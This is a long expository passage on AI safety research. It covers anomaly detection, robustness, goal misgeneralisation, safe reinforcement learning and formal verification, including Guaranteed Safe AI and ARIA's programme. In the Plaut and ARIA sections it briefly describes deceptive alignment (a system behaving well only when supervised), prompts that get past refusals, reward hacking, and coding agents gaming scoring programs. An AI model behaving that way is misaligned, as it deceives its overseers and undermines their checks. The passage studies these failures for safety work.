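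Accuracy would be a misleading measure of an anomaly detector. If 1% of inputs are anomalies, a detector that never raises an alarm is 99% accurate. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore used AUROC, the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen familiar input as more familiar than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. Guessing scores 50% and a perfect detector scores 100%. Their results were worse when the unfamiliar inputs resembled the training data.

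| Training data | Unfamiliar inputs | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Small photographs of ten kinds of object | Photographs of scenes | 95% |
| Handwritten digits | Letters in printed typefaces | 85% |
| Posts from 15 discussion groups | Posts from 5 other groups | 75% |
| Newspaper text | Weblog text | 61% |

A detector with a high AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 inputs are anomalies, and that a detector catches 95% of them but also flags 5% of normal inputs. It raises 95 true alarms and 495 false ones, so only about 16% of its alarms are real, and a person who has to check them all may soon stop looking. Hendrycks and Gimpel warned that AUROC is a poor guide when one class is much rarer than the other, and they also reported AUPR, which takes into account the share of alarms that are real. In one test on news stories, where 4.5% of the stories were on unfamiliar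 subjects, the AUROC was 92% but the AUPR for finding those stories was 56%.

Hendrycks and Gimpel presented the problem as one of safety, writing that estimating when a model is in error is "of great concern to AI Safety" and citing the 2016 agenda, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Their immediate readers were machine learning researchers, to whom they offered standard tests and a simple method to beat. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with coining "out-of-distribution detection" and reports that their baseline was still nontrivial to surpass five years later.

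*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that it is a mistake to detect unfamiliar inputs from a classifier's confidence or internal features. Some detectors flag an input when the classifier's maximum probability is low. But a classifier trained on cats and dogs can have a low maximum probability on a familiar photograph that contains both, and it can confidently label an aeroplane "dog" if the aeroplane happens to have the features it uses to tell dogs from cats. Other detectors measure how far an input lies from the training examples in terms of the classifier's internal features, but training need not produce features that the classifier's task does not require. With a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, one such detector had an AUROC of 0.537 at detecting dogs, barely better than guessing.

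They also tested 14 models trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, detectors based on uncertainty missed more than 60% of the unfamiliar ones on average. If the detector in the example above did as badly, fewer than 8% of its alarms would be real.

The obvious ways to improve anomaly detection have drawbacks. One is to train the classifier to be unsure about odd images. Li, Lu and colleagues found that this usually improved detection of new kinds of object but cut accuracy by more than 10% on distorted images of familiar ones. A robust classifier should treat a blurred dog like a clear one, but this training makes it less certain about the blurred dog. Another method is to add a class for "anything else". When the team trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples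 of everything else, it recognised bottles and cans as foreign but not hamsters or mice. Larger models trained on more varied data do better, though they improve slowly on hard cases. Detection is still possible in principle, since a dog is plainly not a truck, but a system trained only to sort trucks from cars may never learn what makes a dog different.

### Worst cases and average cases

Robustness research asks for more than an alarm, because the system has to get the unusual input right. By 2017 researchers knew that a change too small for a person to see could make a neural network misclassify an image. Most defences addressed particular attacks, and new attacks often defeated them quickly. At MIT, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, began by stating what a defence should guarantee. They wanted to find

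min over θ of the average of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here θ stands for the network's internal numbers, and L is the loss, a measure of how wrong the network is about an image x with label y. The attacker may add any change δ from a permitted set S, for example one that alters no pixel by more than a small amount. The inner part of the formula finds the permitted change that increases the loss most, and the outer part adjusts θ to keep this worst-case loss small on average. In practice, this method, called adversarial training, searches for a harmful change to each training image and then trains the network on the altered image.

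On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the adversarially trained network correctly classified 87.3% of unaltered images and 45.8% of images under the strongest attack the team reported. The same design with ordinary training reached 95.2% on unaltered images, so adversarial training lowered accuracy on these and protected only partially against attack. It worked much better on handwritten digits, where an ordinary network's accuracy fell to 6.4% under a simple attack, while the adversarially trained network kept 89.3% accuracy under a much stronger attack.

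Mądry and colleagues found that small networks could not learn to classify adversarially altered images and ended up giving every image the same label. The guarantee covers only the set S of changes allowed in training, and only if the search finds the worst of them. On handwritten digits, accuracy dropped sharply once the attacker could alter pixels slightly more than in training.

Adversarial robustness became so popular that many researchers simply called it "robustness". Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, instead studied ordinary image corruptions such as snow, fog and motion blur. They measured average performance across these corruptions rather than worst-case performance against an adversary. Their benchmark, ImageNet-C, applies 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet test photographs, each at five levels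 of severity. They discouraged researchers from training on these corruptions because earlier work had shown that a network trained on one type of blur did not necessarily handle another.

Some corruptions are harder than others, so the benchmark compares each network with AlexNet, an early deep network. For a corruption c,

corruption error = 100 × (the network's error rates on c, summed over five severities) / (AlexNet's error rates, summed likewise).

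The mean corruption error is the average over all 15 corruptions. AlexNet scores 100 by construction, and ResNet-50, a newer and more accurate network, scored 76.7. The lower score does not by itself show greater robustness, because ResNet-50 also had a lower error on clean photographs (23.9% against AlexNet's 43.5%). Its error was about 45% lower than AlexNet's on clean images but only about 23% lower on corrupted ones. When Hendrycks and Dietterich measured how much corruption raised each network's error, they found almost no progress from AlexNet to ResNet.

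Attackers had already bypassed one defence against deliberate attacks, but it still made a network noticeably steadier under small everyday changes, such as slight shifts in brightness or position.

### What larger models fixed

ImageNet-C became much less useful once companies began to train on images collected from across the web. These collections already contain blurred, noisy and badly compressed photographs, so the benchmark's corruptions are no longer unfamiliar to models. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduced six stranger distortions, such as rebuilding a photograph from tiles of other pictures or covering it with stickers. The paper compared 58 vision models with 19 people tested in a laboratory. The best models matched or beat the best person on most of the distortions, although people had been far better than models at this kind of task a few years earlier.

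This seems to be real progress on unfamiliar inputs, beyond the effect of a larger training set, but it does not mean that models see as people do. People and models scored between 0 and 0.4 for agreement in their mistakes, where 0 is no more than chance and 1 means mistakes on exactly the same images. Individual models also had large gaps. One large model recognised 99.8% of clean images but only 24.6% of those covered with stickers, averaged over all levels of difficulty. After training on the distortions, it reached 67.4%. Adding the new conditions to the training data is still the most dependable remedy, but it requires knowing them in advance.

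For language models that act as agents, unfamiliar input may be a reworded request, a broken tool or a database that returns its columns in a new order. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, Princeton, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on general assistant tasks and simulated customer service. It borrowed its criteria from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures are dangerous. The study ran each task five times, repeated it in five paraphrases, and made tools fail at random.

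One of their measures shows why average success is not enough. If an agent succeeds on a task with frequency p, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, because a user knows what to expect. One that succeeds four times in five scores only 0.36.

Most models handled broken tools and rearranged data well. Newer models were also better calibrated, meaning their stated confidence was closer to their actual success rate, and they broke fewer of the customer service rules. But consistency stayed low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Some models still did worse when the same request was reworded. On the general assistant tasks, newer models were no better at telling which of their own answers were wrong. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in ability brought only small gains in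 overall reliability. The newest models they tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are older than the leading models of late 2026, so the gap between ability and reliability may have narrowed since.

Recognising a mistake also does not give an agent the skill to avoid it. In *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026), a separate model accurately detected tool calls that the agent had no basis for making, even with unfamiliar tools. The agent still completed only about 2% of the unfamiliar tasks, because most of its failures were of other kinds. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, notes that an agent's plan can look coherent after its assumptions stop being true, which makes such failures hard to detect early.

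In all these cases, the system fails to do its task properly. But Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent could be consistent, robust and well calibrated and still pursue goals its user does not want.

### When skills carry over and goals do not

Distribution shift can also lead an agent to pursue the wrong goal. The standard example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which Krueger co-wrote with Lauro Langosco and others. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past enemies to reach a coin. The reward was correct, since the agent earned points only for the coin. But during training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the far wall, jumping over gaps and avoiding enemies as skilfully as before.

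Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue a goal its designers did not intend. In one example, getting the coin and going to the right earned an agent the same points during training, so the reward did not distinguish between the two goals. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states the problem formally, saying that if a training environment is ambiguous between the intended goal and a substantially different one, training may produce an agent that pursues the different one elsewhere.

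The CoinRun agent's skills are intact, unlike those of the car that cannot see in snow. Its failure is not reward hacking either, because the reward had no loophole. The agent is misaligned by Krueger's narrow definition, but *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) calls goal misgeneralisation an "out-of-distribution robustness failure". Both descriptions are reasonable, so goal misgeneralisation is a good case for testing whether methods from robustness research carry over to goals.

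More varied training helps here too. In the 2021 experiments, the more often the coin appeared in random places during training, the less often the agent ignored it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that scattering the coin over the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to learn to find coins anywhere. As with snow and stickers, though, the designer has to know what to vary, which is easier after watching the agent miss the coin.

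Other remedies need less foresight but have been tested more narrowly. In *CoinRun* (2023), a specially designed agent kept learning in the changed levels without any reward information and sought out the coin. The work on tree-based models trains agents whose rules a person can read. In a small grid world, the rules showed that an agent was heading for a fixed corner instead of the goal that happened to be there. A developer could catch this before release if the rules are short enough to read.

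### Plaut's agenda of generalisation and caution

Benjamin Plaut, of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, has built a research agenda on the link between distribution shift and safety. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut reasons that developers would presumably not release a system that behaved badly in training, so if it behaves badly afterwards, the likely cause is some difference between training and use. Plaut's examples include pneumonia detectors that did worse on X-rays from other hospitals, and the Uber vehicle's failure to identify a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. Plaut also treats prompts designed to get past a language model's refusals as a deliberate form of distribution shift.

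Plaut extends the argument to AI systems that escape human control. A system might behave well under supervision and badly without it, which researchers call deceptive alignment. The relevant distribution shift is then the change from supervised to unsupervised use. This description fits, but the usual methods are hard to apply because examples of what a system does when it believes nobody is watching are much harder to collect than, say, night photographs for a training set. Plaut grants that the framework leaves out some failures, including those that developers saw in training and accepted, and harm from several agents that are each safe alone.

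Plaut wants agents to recognise unfamiliar situations and then ask for help or do something known to be safe. Plaut rejects three alternatives. Training cannot cover every situation, because the world keeps changing. A system cannot always generalise correctly, because the training data may not contain the answer. For example, a coffee-making robot that has only worked on clear counters has no way to tell whether breaking a vase is good, bad or neutral. Finally, people cannot check every action of every system.

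Plaut's group tried this on CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024). An agent could ask a second agent, which knew the changed levels, what to do next. Asking for help improved the results, but an agent that relied on uncertainty about its own actions usually asked at the far wall, after it had passed the coin. Using a standard anomaly detector to decide when to ask worked better, but only about as well as asking at random moments.

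To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained a policy directly on the changed levels to decide when to ask. When it could see the screen, it asked 11.4% of the time with the coin present and never with the coin absent. When it had only the first agent's internal representation of the screen, it asked 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent. They concluded that the agent did not represent the coin at all. Going right had been enough to earn the reward in training, so the agent did not need to register the coin. Li, Lu and colleagues found the same cause in image classifiers, which do not learn features that their task does not require. Anomaly detection and goal misgeneralisation therefore share a difficulty, although the detectors do not solve both.

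Plaut also reports a 2026 follow-up in which the helper, once asked, kept control for the rest of the level. The more sophisticated detectors did no better than deciding at random at the start of each level whether to ask. One of the two best methods was the maximum-probability rule, essentially Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline applied to actions. The other ignored the screen and asked for help with a fixed probability at each step, so longer attempts were more likely to get help. Plaut suggests that a small yellow object in a new place is a subtler change than these detectors usually face.

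Even the best methods had only moderate success. The heuristic works in CoinRun because running to the wall does no harm, so the agent can get help late. But if the wrong goal were dangerous, the agent might reach it before asking for help.

Plaut and colleagues have also proved that asking for help can work in principle. An agent that learns purely by trial and error cannot know which of two untried actions is disastrous until it tries one. The proof covers an agent that can consult a mentor and whose knowledge of one situation carries over to similar ones. With the right method, such an agent's average shortfall relative to the mentor and its rate of asking both shrink towards zero over time, even when some mistakes are irreparable. But the proof also assumes that the agent can measure exactly how similar two situations are. In practice it would need a detector for that, and the detectors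 failed on CoinRun.

Results with language models are more encouraging, though they concern caution more than goals. Plaut's group tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. The probabilities that chat-trained models assigned to their answers did not match how often they were right, but higher probabilities still went with correct answers, especially in more capable models. In another experiment, the group told 12 models acting as agents to quit a task if they could not rule out harm. Across 144 simulated tasks, average safety scores rose by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, and helpfulness fell by only 0.03. The group did not compare this with an instruction that only urged care, so the improvement may not have come from the option to quit.

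A misaligned agent might choose neither to ask for help nor to quit. Plaut accepts this and intends the method for use during training, to produce agents that are uncertain about their true objective and so have a reason to ask. The method is not meant to catch an agent that is already deceptive.

Nobody yet knows how well any of this would work on goal misgeneralisation in a language model. Plaut knows of no demonstration of goal misgeneralisation outside video games and no systematic study of it in language models, although reward hacking in those models has had plenty of attention. Such a study would first have to establish which situations are new to the model. The CoinRun researchers could do this because they knew where every training coin had been, but the companies that make leading language models mostly do not publish their training data.

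## Safe reinforcement learning and safety-critical control

Engineers who build controllers for aircraft, robots and power plants use "safe" in a narrow sense, to mean that a system never violates a specified constraint, such as a minimum distance from a wall. Weld and Etzioni used the word in much the same way in 1994. Reinforcement learning makes such constraints hard to satisfy, because an agent that learns by trial and error has to try actions before it knows what they do. Safe reinforcement learning is the attempt to make the agent respect safety constraints during training, deployment, or both.

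### Working backwards from the crash

Control engineers had methods for keeping systems out of dangerous states long before deep learning. In reachability analysis, an engineer works out every state from which a system can no longer avoid a failure. Suppose a car is heading for a wall and its brakes can slow it by at most 2.5 m/s each second. From speed v it needs v²/(2 × 2.5) = v²/5 metres to stop, which is 5 m at 5 m/s and 20 m at 10 m/s. A car with less than v²/5 metres left is certain to crash. The engineer can therefore let a learning agent drive freely while the car has more than that distance left, and override it with full braking when the distance falls to v²/5.

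School physics is enough to find the doomed region for the car, but for most systems the engineer has to compute it numerically, starting from the failures and working backwards to the states that lead to them whatever the controller does. The usual method divides each variable into a grid. With 100 values per variable, two variables give 10,000 combinations to check and six give a trillion. The method therefore suits systems with few variables and well-understood physics. Two aircraft on a collision course come fairly close to this, which probably helps explain why researchers could verify the US aircraft collision avoidance system, the success that Amodei and colleagues cited in 2016. People are harder to model. *Human-AI Safety* (2024), which proposes combining control theory with generative AI, credits control theory with rigorous ways to certify interactive systems, but finds that hand-engineered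 representations and rigid models of human behaviour have limited it.

### Safe learning in 2015

Safe exploration had its own survey before the 2016 agenda. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) defines the field as learning to earn a high expected reward in problems where it matters to ensure reasonable performance, respect safety constraints, or both. This is broader than the control engineer's definition, since a method can qualify without imposing a hard limit. The survey divides the methods into those that change what the agent maximises and those that change how it explores.

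García and Fernández give an example of why an agent might need an objective other than maximising average reward. If we ignore a small term common to both, one policy earns 311 on average but sometimes only 44, while another always earns 310. An agent that maximises its average reward picks the first policy to gain one point, whereas one that maximises its worst outcome picks the second. But an agent that considers only the worst case bases everything it does on severe events that may never happen, and García and Fernández report a test in a simulated cliff world where the resulting pessimism could do more harm than good.

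Other methods subtract a penalty for risk, such as the probability of ending in an error state. But the agent has to learn this probability by visiting error states repeatedly, which for a helicopter means crashing many times. García and Fernández conclude that no agent can avoid bad situations entirely in a dangerous setting without some outside knowledge. Demonstrations or a teacher can supply this knowledge. García and Fernández trace agents that ask a teacher for help back to 1997, long before Plaut's group tried the idea on CoinRun.

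### A limit on the average

The most widely used formalism for safe reinforcement learning is the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of the states a system can be in, the actions available, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and the reward. The constrained version adds a cost, which counts harm separately. If J_r(π) is the expected total reward of a policy π and J_c(π) its expected total cost, the agent should

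maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d,

where d is a limit that a person chooses.

Suppose a delivery vehicle can take a fast route, with a reward of 10 and 0.2 expected collisions per trip, or a slow route, with a reward of 6 and no collisions. The limit d is 0.05 collisions per trip. If the vehicle takes the fast route with probability p, the expected number of collisions per trip is 0.2p and the expected reward is 10p + 6(1 − p). Under this limit p can be at most 0.25, so the best policy takes the fast route a quarter of the time, for an expected reward of 7.

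This policy satisfies the constraint and still has about one collision in every 20 trips. All the collisions happen on the fast route, where the expected number per trip is four times the limit. The constraint limits only the average over trips, so it doesn't protect the passengers on a particular one. García and Fernández list this among the drawbacks of the approach, along with the difficulty of choosing the limit. New York State's tax department had nevertheless already used constrained learning by then to optimise tax collection under legal, business and resource constraints.

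A designer could instead penalise the vehicle for each collision and train it to maximise reward minus penalties. With a penalty of f per collision, the fast route is worth 10 − 0.2f, which equals the slow route's 6 when f is 20. The vehicle always takes the fast route if the penalty is lower than 20 and never takes it if the penalty is higher. A designer who guesses 15 therefore gets four times the acceptable number of collisions. In practice, designers can't calculate the right penalty because they don't know the collision rates beforehand. With a constraint, the designer chooses the acceptable collision rate, and a training algorithm called a Lagrangian method raises the penalty when collisions exceed that rate and lowers it when they fall below it.

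### Safety Gym

Safe exploration researchers had been testing their methods on different tasks and with different metrics, so nobody could tell which methods worked best. In November 2019 OpenAI released a shared benchmark, Safety Gym, which Ray, Achiam and Amodei described in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Amodei had been the lead author of the 2016 agenda. Ray and colleagues proposed that the field adopt constrained reinforcement learning, partly because it matches how safety engineers already work, by keeping a system away from hazards.

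In Safety Gym, a simulated robot has to reach a target, press a button or push a box while avoiding hazards such as forbidden zones, fragile vases, pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. At each step, the agent receives a reward for progress and a separate cost of 1 if it has just done something unsafe. The layout changes at random with every attempt, so the agent cannot memorise a route. Ray and colleagues measured the cost both at the end of training and averaged over all of training, because the goal of safe exploration is to limit harm during learning.

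The table shows their results over 18 environments, scaled so that PPO, a standard algorithm, scores 1. PPO and TRPO both ignore costs. CPO (constrained policy optimization), which Achiam had helped develop, recalculates its penalty from scratch at each update.

| Method | Reward | Excess cost after training | Cost rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
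| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| PPO with adjustable fine | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO with adjustable fine | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |

Agents trained with adjustable penalties came close to meeting the safety limit but lost between two thirds and three quarters of their reward. CPO kept most of the reward but exceeded the limit by a wide margin, contradicting an earlier result in its favour. OpenAI's announcement, *Safety Gym* (2019), acknowledged that the hardest environments might be too difficult for the methods of the time. Even the most careful learners did about a quarter as much damage during training as an agent that ignored safety, which is acceptable in a simulator but much less so for a robot that learns around people.

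Some of the benchmark's environments contain a vase that the agent can hit without penalty. An agent that smashes the vase still counts as safe under the benchmark's definition. Constraints therefore do not solve the 2016 agenda's problem that designers may not list every object the agent should avoid damaging.

Ray and colleagues acknowledged this objection, that constraints might simply move the alignment problem around, since somebody now has to specify a cost function as well as a reward. They replied that a system can learn costs from human judgements just as it can learn rewards. They also conjectured that prohibitions would transfer between tasks better than goals do, because a rule against striking people applies whatever a robot is assembling. The conjecture is plausible for that rule, but Safety Gym does not test it, because its programmers wrote all the costs by hand.

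### Barrier functions

A control barrier function limits every run of a system, where a constrained decision process limits only the average. The engineer chooses a quantity h that is positive when the system is safe and zero at the boundary, and requires at every moment that

dh/dt ≥ −λh,

where λ sets how fast the system may approach the boundary. For a robot moving towards a wall, h can be the distance x in metres. With λ = 0.5 per second, the robot may approach at no more than 0.5x metres per second, which is 5 m/s at a distance of 10 m and 1 m/s at 2 m. Its distance from the wall then never falls below its starting distance times e^(−0.5t). A robot that starts 10 m away is still at least 3.7 m away after two seconds and 1.4 m away after four, and it never touches the wall.

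Engineers can use this condition as a filter on a learned policy. The policy proposes a command, and a small optimisation program sends the system the nearest command that satisfies the condition. The policy needs no retraining, and the guarantee holds even if the policy has learned badly.

The guarantee depends on the engineer's model of the robot. To follow the rule from 5 m/s, the robot must be able to brake at 2.5 m/s². On ice, the same robot might manage only 1 m/s², so it would need 12.5 m to stop and would hit a wall 10 m away, even though its speed was within the rule. Smaller errors in the model do less harm. If the robot sometimes moves up to 0.1 m/s faster than the model predicts, it can overshoot the boundary by at most 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 m, and the engineer can allow for this by drawing the boundary 20 cm in front of the wall.

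In *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*, Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026) tested such a filter on two real robots. The filter enforced limits on each joint's position, speed and torque, and a minimum distance between the robot's own parts. For the Unitree H1, a humanoid with 19 joints, they used a policy already trained with a safe reinforcement learning method that randomly ended attempts when the robot broke a limit. On the real robot, the policy still caused 10.04 violations per second. The filter reduced this to 0.80, and it eliminated violations on the other robot, an arm.

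In simulation, where the model of the robot is almost exact, the filter allowed no violations. The real humanoid has no force sensors, so the software must estimate the impact of each footstep from other measurements, and the estimate arrives slightly late. Muraccioli and colleagues think this delay probably contributed to the remaining violations. They also point out that the guarantee does not hold when no command can satisfy all the limits at once.

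The experiment concerns one humanoid, and most of its constraints protect the machine more than the people near it. Still, it shows how much can go wrong when a constraint learned in simulation is applied in the real world, another case of distribution shift. Other researchers apply barrier functions during training or learn them from recorded data, and *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) cites examples of both. Learning a barrier function avoids deriving h by hand, but the result offers no guarantee until someone verifies it.

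### Constraints that nobody can write down

Some safety constraints are hard to specify because no sensor can measure whether they are met. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a chatbot that must not give harmful advice. Harm is harder to measure than the distance to a wall because it depends on many facts about the person who follows the advice, and people disagree about what counts as harm. A designer could instead forbid advice that the system "believes" to be harmful, but this requires a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. A measurable proxy, such as the number of complaints, is open to Goodhart's law, just as rewards are.

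Sometimes engineers can formally specify what a whole system must do even when they can't do so for one of its parts. Nobody can prove that a car's camera software is correct, because nobody can formally define what makes a patch of pixels a pedestrian. But an engineer can state in terms of positions and speeds that the car must not hit anyone, which is the property that matters. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest similarly concrete constraints on powerful technology, such as that nobody can log into a computer without the right credentials and that DNA synthesisers cannot make certain listed pathogens.

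The other obvious remedy, and the one Ray and colleagues had in mind, is to learn the constraint from people. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that most kinds of human data, even in unlimited amounts, fit many different reward functions. CoinRun's training levels also fit more than one reward function.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues nevertheless want to extend such guarantees to AI systems that could threaten human survival. The group of 17 includes Bengio, specialists in formal verification, and Russell and Tegmark, who had co-written the research agenda behind the 2015 open letter. They argue that such systems should meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear power plants, and that testing alone cannot show that they do. Testers may miss a failure, and a deceptive system might recognise a test and behave well during it. They cite civil engineering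 as a precedent. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade.

Dalrymple and colleagues call an AI system "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a quantitative guarantee built from three components. The world model describes how the system's outputs affect the world, the safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and the verifier checks that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. The wall example has a simple version of each: the equations of motion, the rule that x must stay above zero, and the proof that it does. They rank the possible versions of each component by how much safety they would provide.

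| Component | Weakest version | Intermediate version | Strongest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | None, with assumptions left implicit in the training data | Causal models that human experts have audited | None needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |
| Safety specification | None | Handwritten rules for limited properties | A complete account of everything people might want |
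| Verifier | No quantitative guarantee | Automated search for inputs that cause failures | A proof short enough for people to read and check |

A safety guarantee can be an upper limit on the probability of harm rather than an absolute assurance, and it can allow for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that is provably safe for n steps in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. When ε is 0.001, this lower bound is about 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000. A system that runs for a long time would therefore need either an extremely accurate model or frequent new proofs.

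### Objections and replies

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a software-testing tool with about a million users, argued in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even a small language model is far too large for existing verification tools. Hatfield-Dodds added that a proof about the system's effects on the world would still require showing that the world model matches the world. Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that every safety method rests on assumptions about the world and that a world model at least makes them explicit enough to inspect. That is an advantage, though explicit assumptions can still be false.

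Andrew Dickson made the same point with examples in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Engineers verified the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but their proof covered faults in the code, not whether the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one estimate software accounts for only a fifth of the risk. Despite enormous investment, self-driving cars have no proof that they will not crash. Biology is harder still, since a leading simulation in 2022 covered only 20 minutes in the life of a single very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Dickson accepted that AI would help to find proofs, but doubted that it would help enough with models and specifications before the dangers arrived. AI systems have since become very good at formal proof, so the disagreement is now mainly about models and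 specifications.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by one of the proposal's co-authors, answers both critics by arguing that a model can be reliable without being exact. It may only have to establish that a temperature stays below 50 degrees, without predicting the temperature. Likewise, nobody has to simulate a whole body to show that a virus cannot infect people. It would be enough to check each of the virus's proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, and forbid any virus that might get in. This cautious check would also forbid some useful gene therapies. But even a cautious model protects only against the dangers that its authors thought to include. A check on how viruses enter cells would miss another route to harm that Dickson had mentioned, in which somebody uses gene-editing tools to insert a dangerous sequence directly into a cell.

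The reply also describes a way to use a powerful controller without proving that the controller itself is safe. The verifier checks only that a simpler backup controller could still keep the system safe after the next couple of steps. If it couldn't, the backup takes over. In the earlier example of the car and the wall, the backup is full braking. The guarantee holds only while the model is right, so a monitor compares what happens with what the model predicted and switches to the backup if they diverge. One commenter on the reply approved of monitoring but called it "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee", which seems too harsh given that the guarantee depends on the model. But monitoring makes safety depend partly on anomaly detection. Comparing a predicted voltage with a measured one is much easier than recognising a strange photograph, so the monitor may work well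 on a power grid and poorly in a busy street.

In a reply, the co-author limits the proposal's scope more than the original paper does, describing it as safety engineering for AI systems that may be too dangerous to deal with directly. The reply says the proposal is not meant to change what such systems want. People would keep the AI contained and release only answers that pass the verifier. If the verifier also proves that only one correct answer exists, the AI can only give that answer or stay silent, so it has almost no way to include anything harmful. The method suits power grids, supply chains and other settings that science understands well, but the co-author does not expect it to produce safe chatbots. Another commenter asked how anyone would write a cautious model of human psychology, since manipulation is one of the dangers that containment is meant to prevent. The commenter also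 asked what share of useful work the verified tasks would cover.

On this account, the proposal applies the barrier filter's logic to catastrophic risk. The verifier is supposed to protect people even if the AI has the wrong goals, just as the filter protects the wall even if the policy is badly trained. Accident research and catastrophe-focused work share a method here, but the method does not align the AI, and it protects only where somebody can write down both the danger and the relevant part of the world.

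### The UK programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, put the idea into practice with Safeguarded AI, a programme that began in mid-2024 under Dalrymple. The aim was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. A successful demonstration would then help build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

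The programme has since changed course twice. In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, it cancelled a competition to choose a team to develop specialised machine learning. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general-purpose models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have the necessary skills anyway. The £18 million set aside for the team went to software tools for writing and checking proofs. ARIA later dropped a planned call to fund applications that control physical equipment, and turned to cybersecurity. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann, another co-author of the 2024 proposal, took over as director.

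The revised plan, which Ammann set out in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026, also gives up on an early international agreement about gatekeepers. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with software that attackers cannot break into. Ammann cites an earlier American programme in which verified components, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attack on real machines, including a crewed helicopter. Such proofs used to take too much expert labour to apply widely, and Ammann hopes that AI can now do most of that work. A proof checker is also harder to fool than the scoring programs that coding agents have learned to game, because the code must be correct in every case, not only the tested ones. A proof is still only as good as its specification, so Ammann expects people to concentrate their checking on the specification.

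According to ARIA's current programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, the programme has a budget of £59 million, of which £22 million goes to eight cybersecurity projects. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. ARIA says it changed direction because of the speed of AI progress, not because the original method failed. But the change moves the programme towards software, where even its critics think verification works, and away from the physical systems where they doubted it most. Ammann still intends to return to power grids, medical devices and other physical systems as the tools mature, but the programme is due to end in late 2027.

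## Unsolved Problems in ML Safety and the program built on it

The programme that Dan Hendrycks began to build in 2021 relies on the usual practice in machine learning, in which someone defines a problem and publishes a test for it, and many researchers compete for the best score. Dalrymple and colleagues, by contrast, wanted mathematical guarantees. Hendrycks was still a doctoral student at Berkeley and had already helped create the 2016 baseline for anomaly detection and the ImageNet-C benchmark.

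In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), Dan Hendrycks, Nicholas Carlini (then at Google), John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt set out the problems they thought most in need of work. Schulman and Steinhardt had also co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* five years earlier.

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* defines ML Safety as machine learning research that makes the adoption of the technology more beneficial, "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". A long-tail risk is a rare event with very large effects. This definition is broader than the 2016 definition of an accident because it does not depend on what a designer intended or on whether somebody meant harm. It is also vague about scale, since "long-term" could mean the next decade of self-driving cars or the arrival of machines far more capable than people.

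"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" draws on engineering to argue for starting safety work early. It cites a report for the US Department of Defense, which found that about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety come early in its development. The paper also argues that competition can't be relied on to produce safe products. Boeing, for example, made unsafe design choices on the 737 MAX to keep pace with competitors, and two crashes killed 346 people.

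### Four areas and their tests

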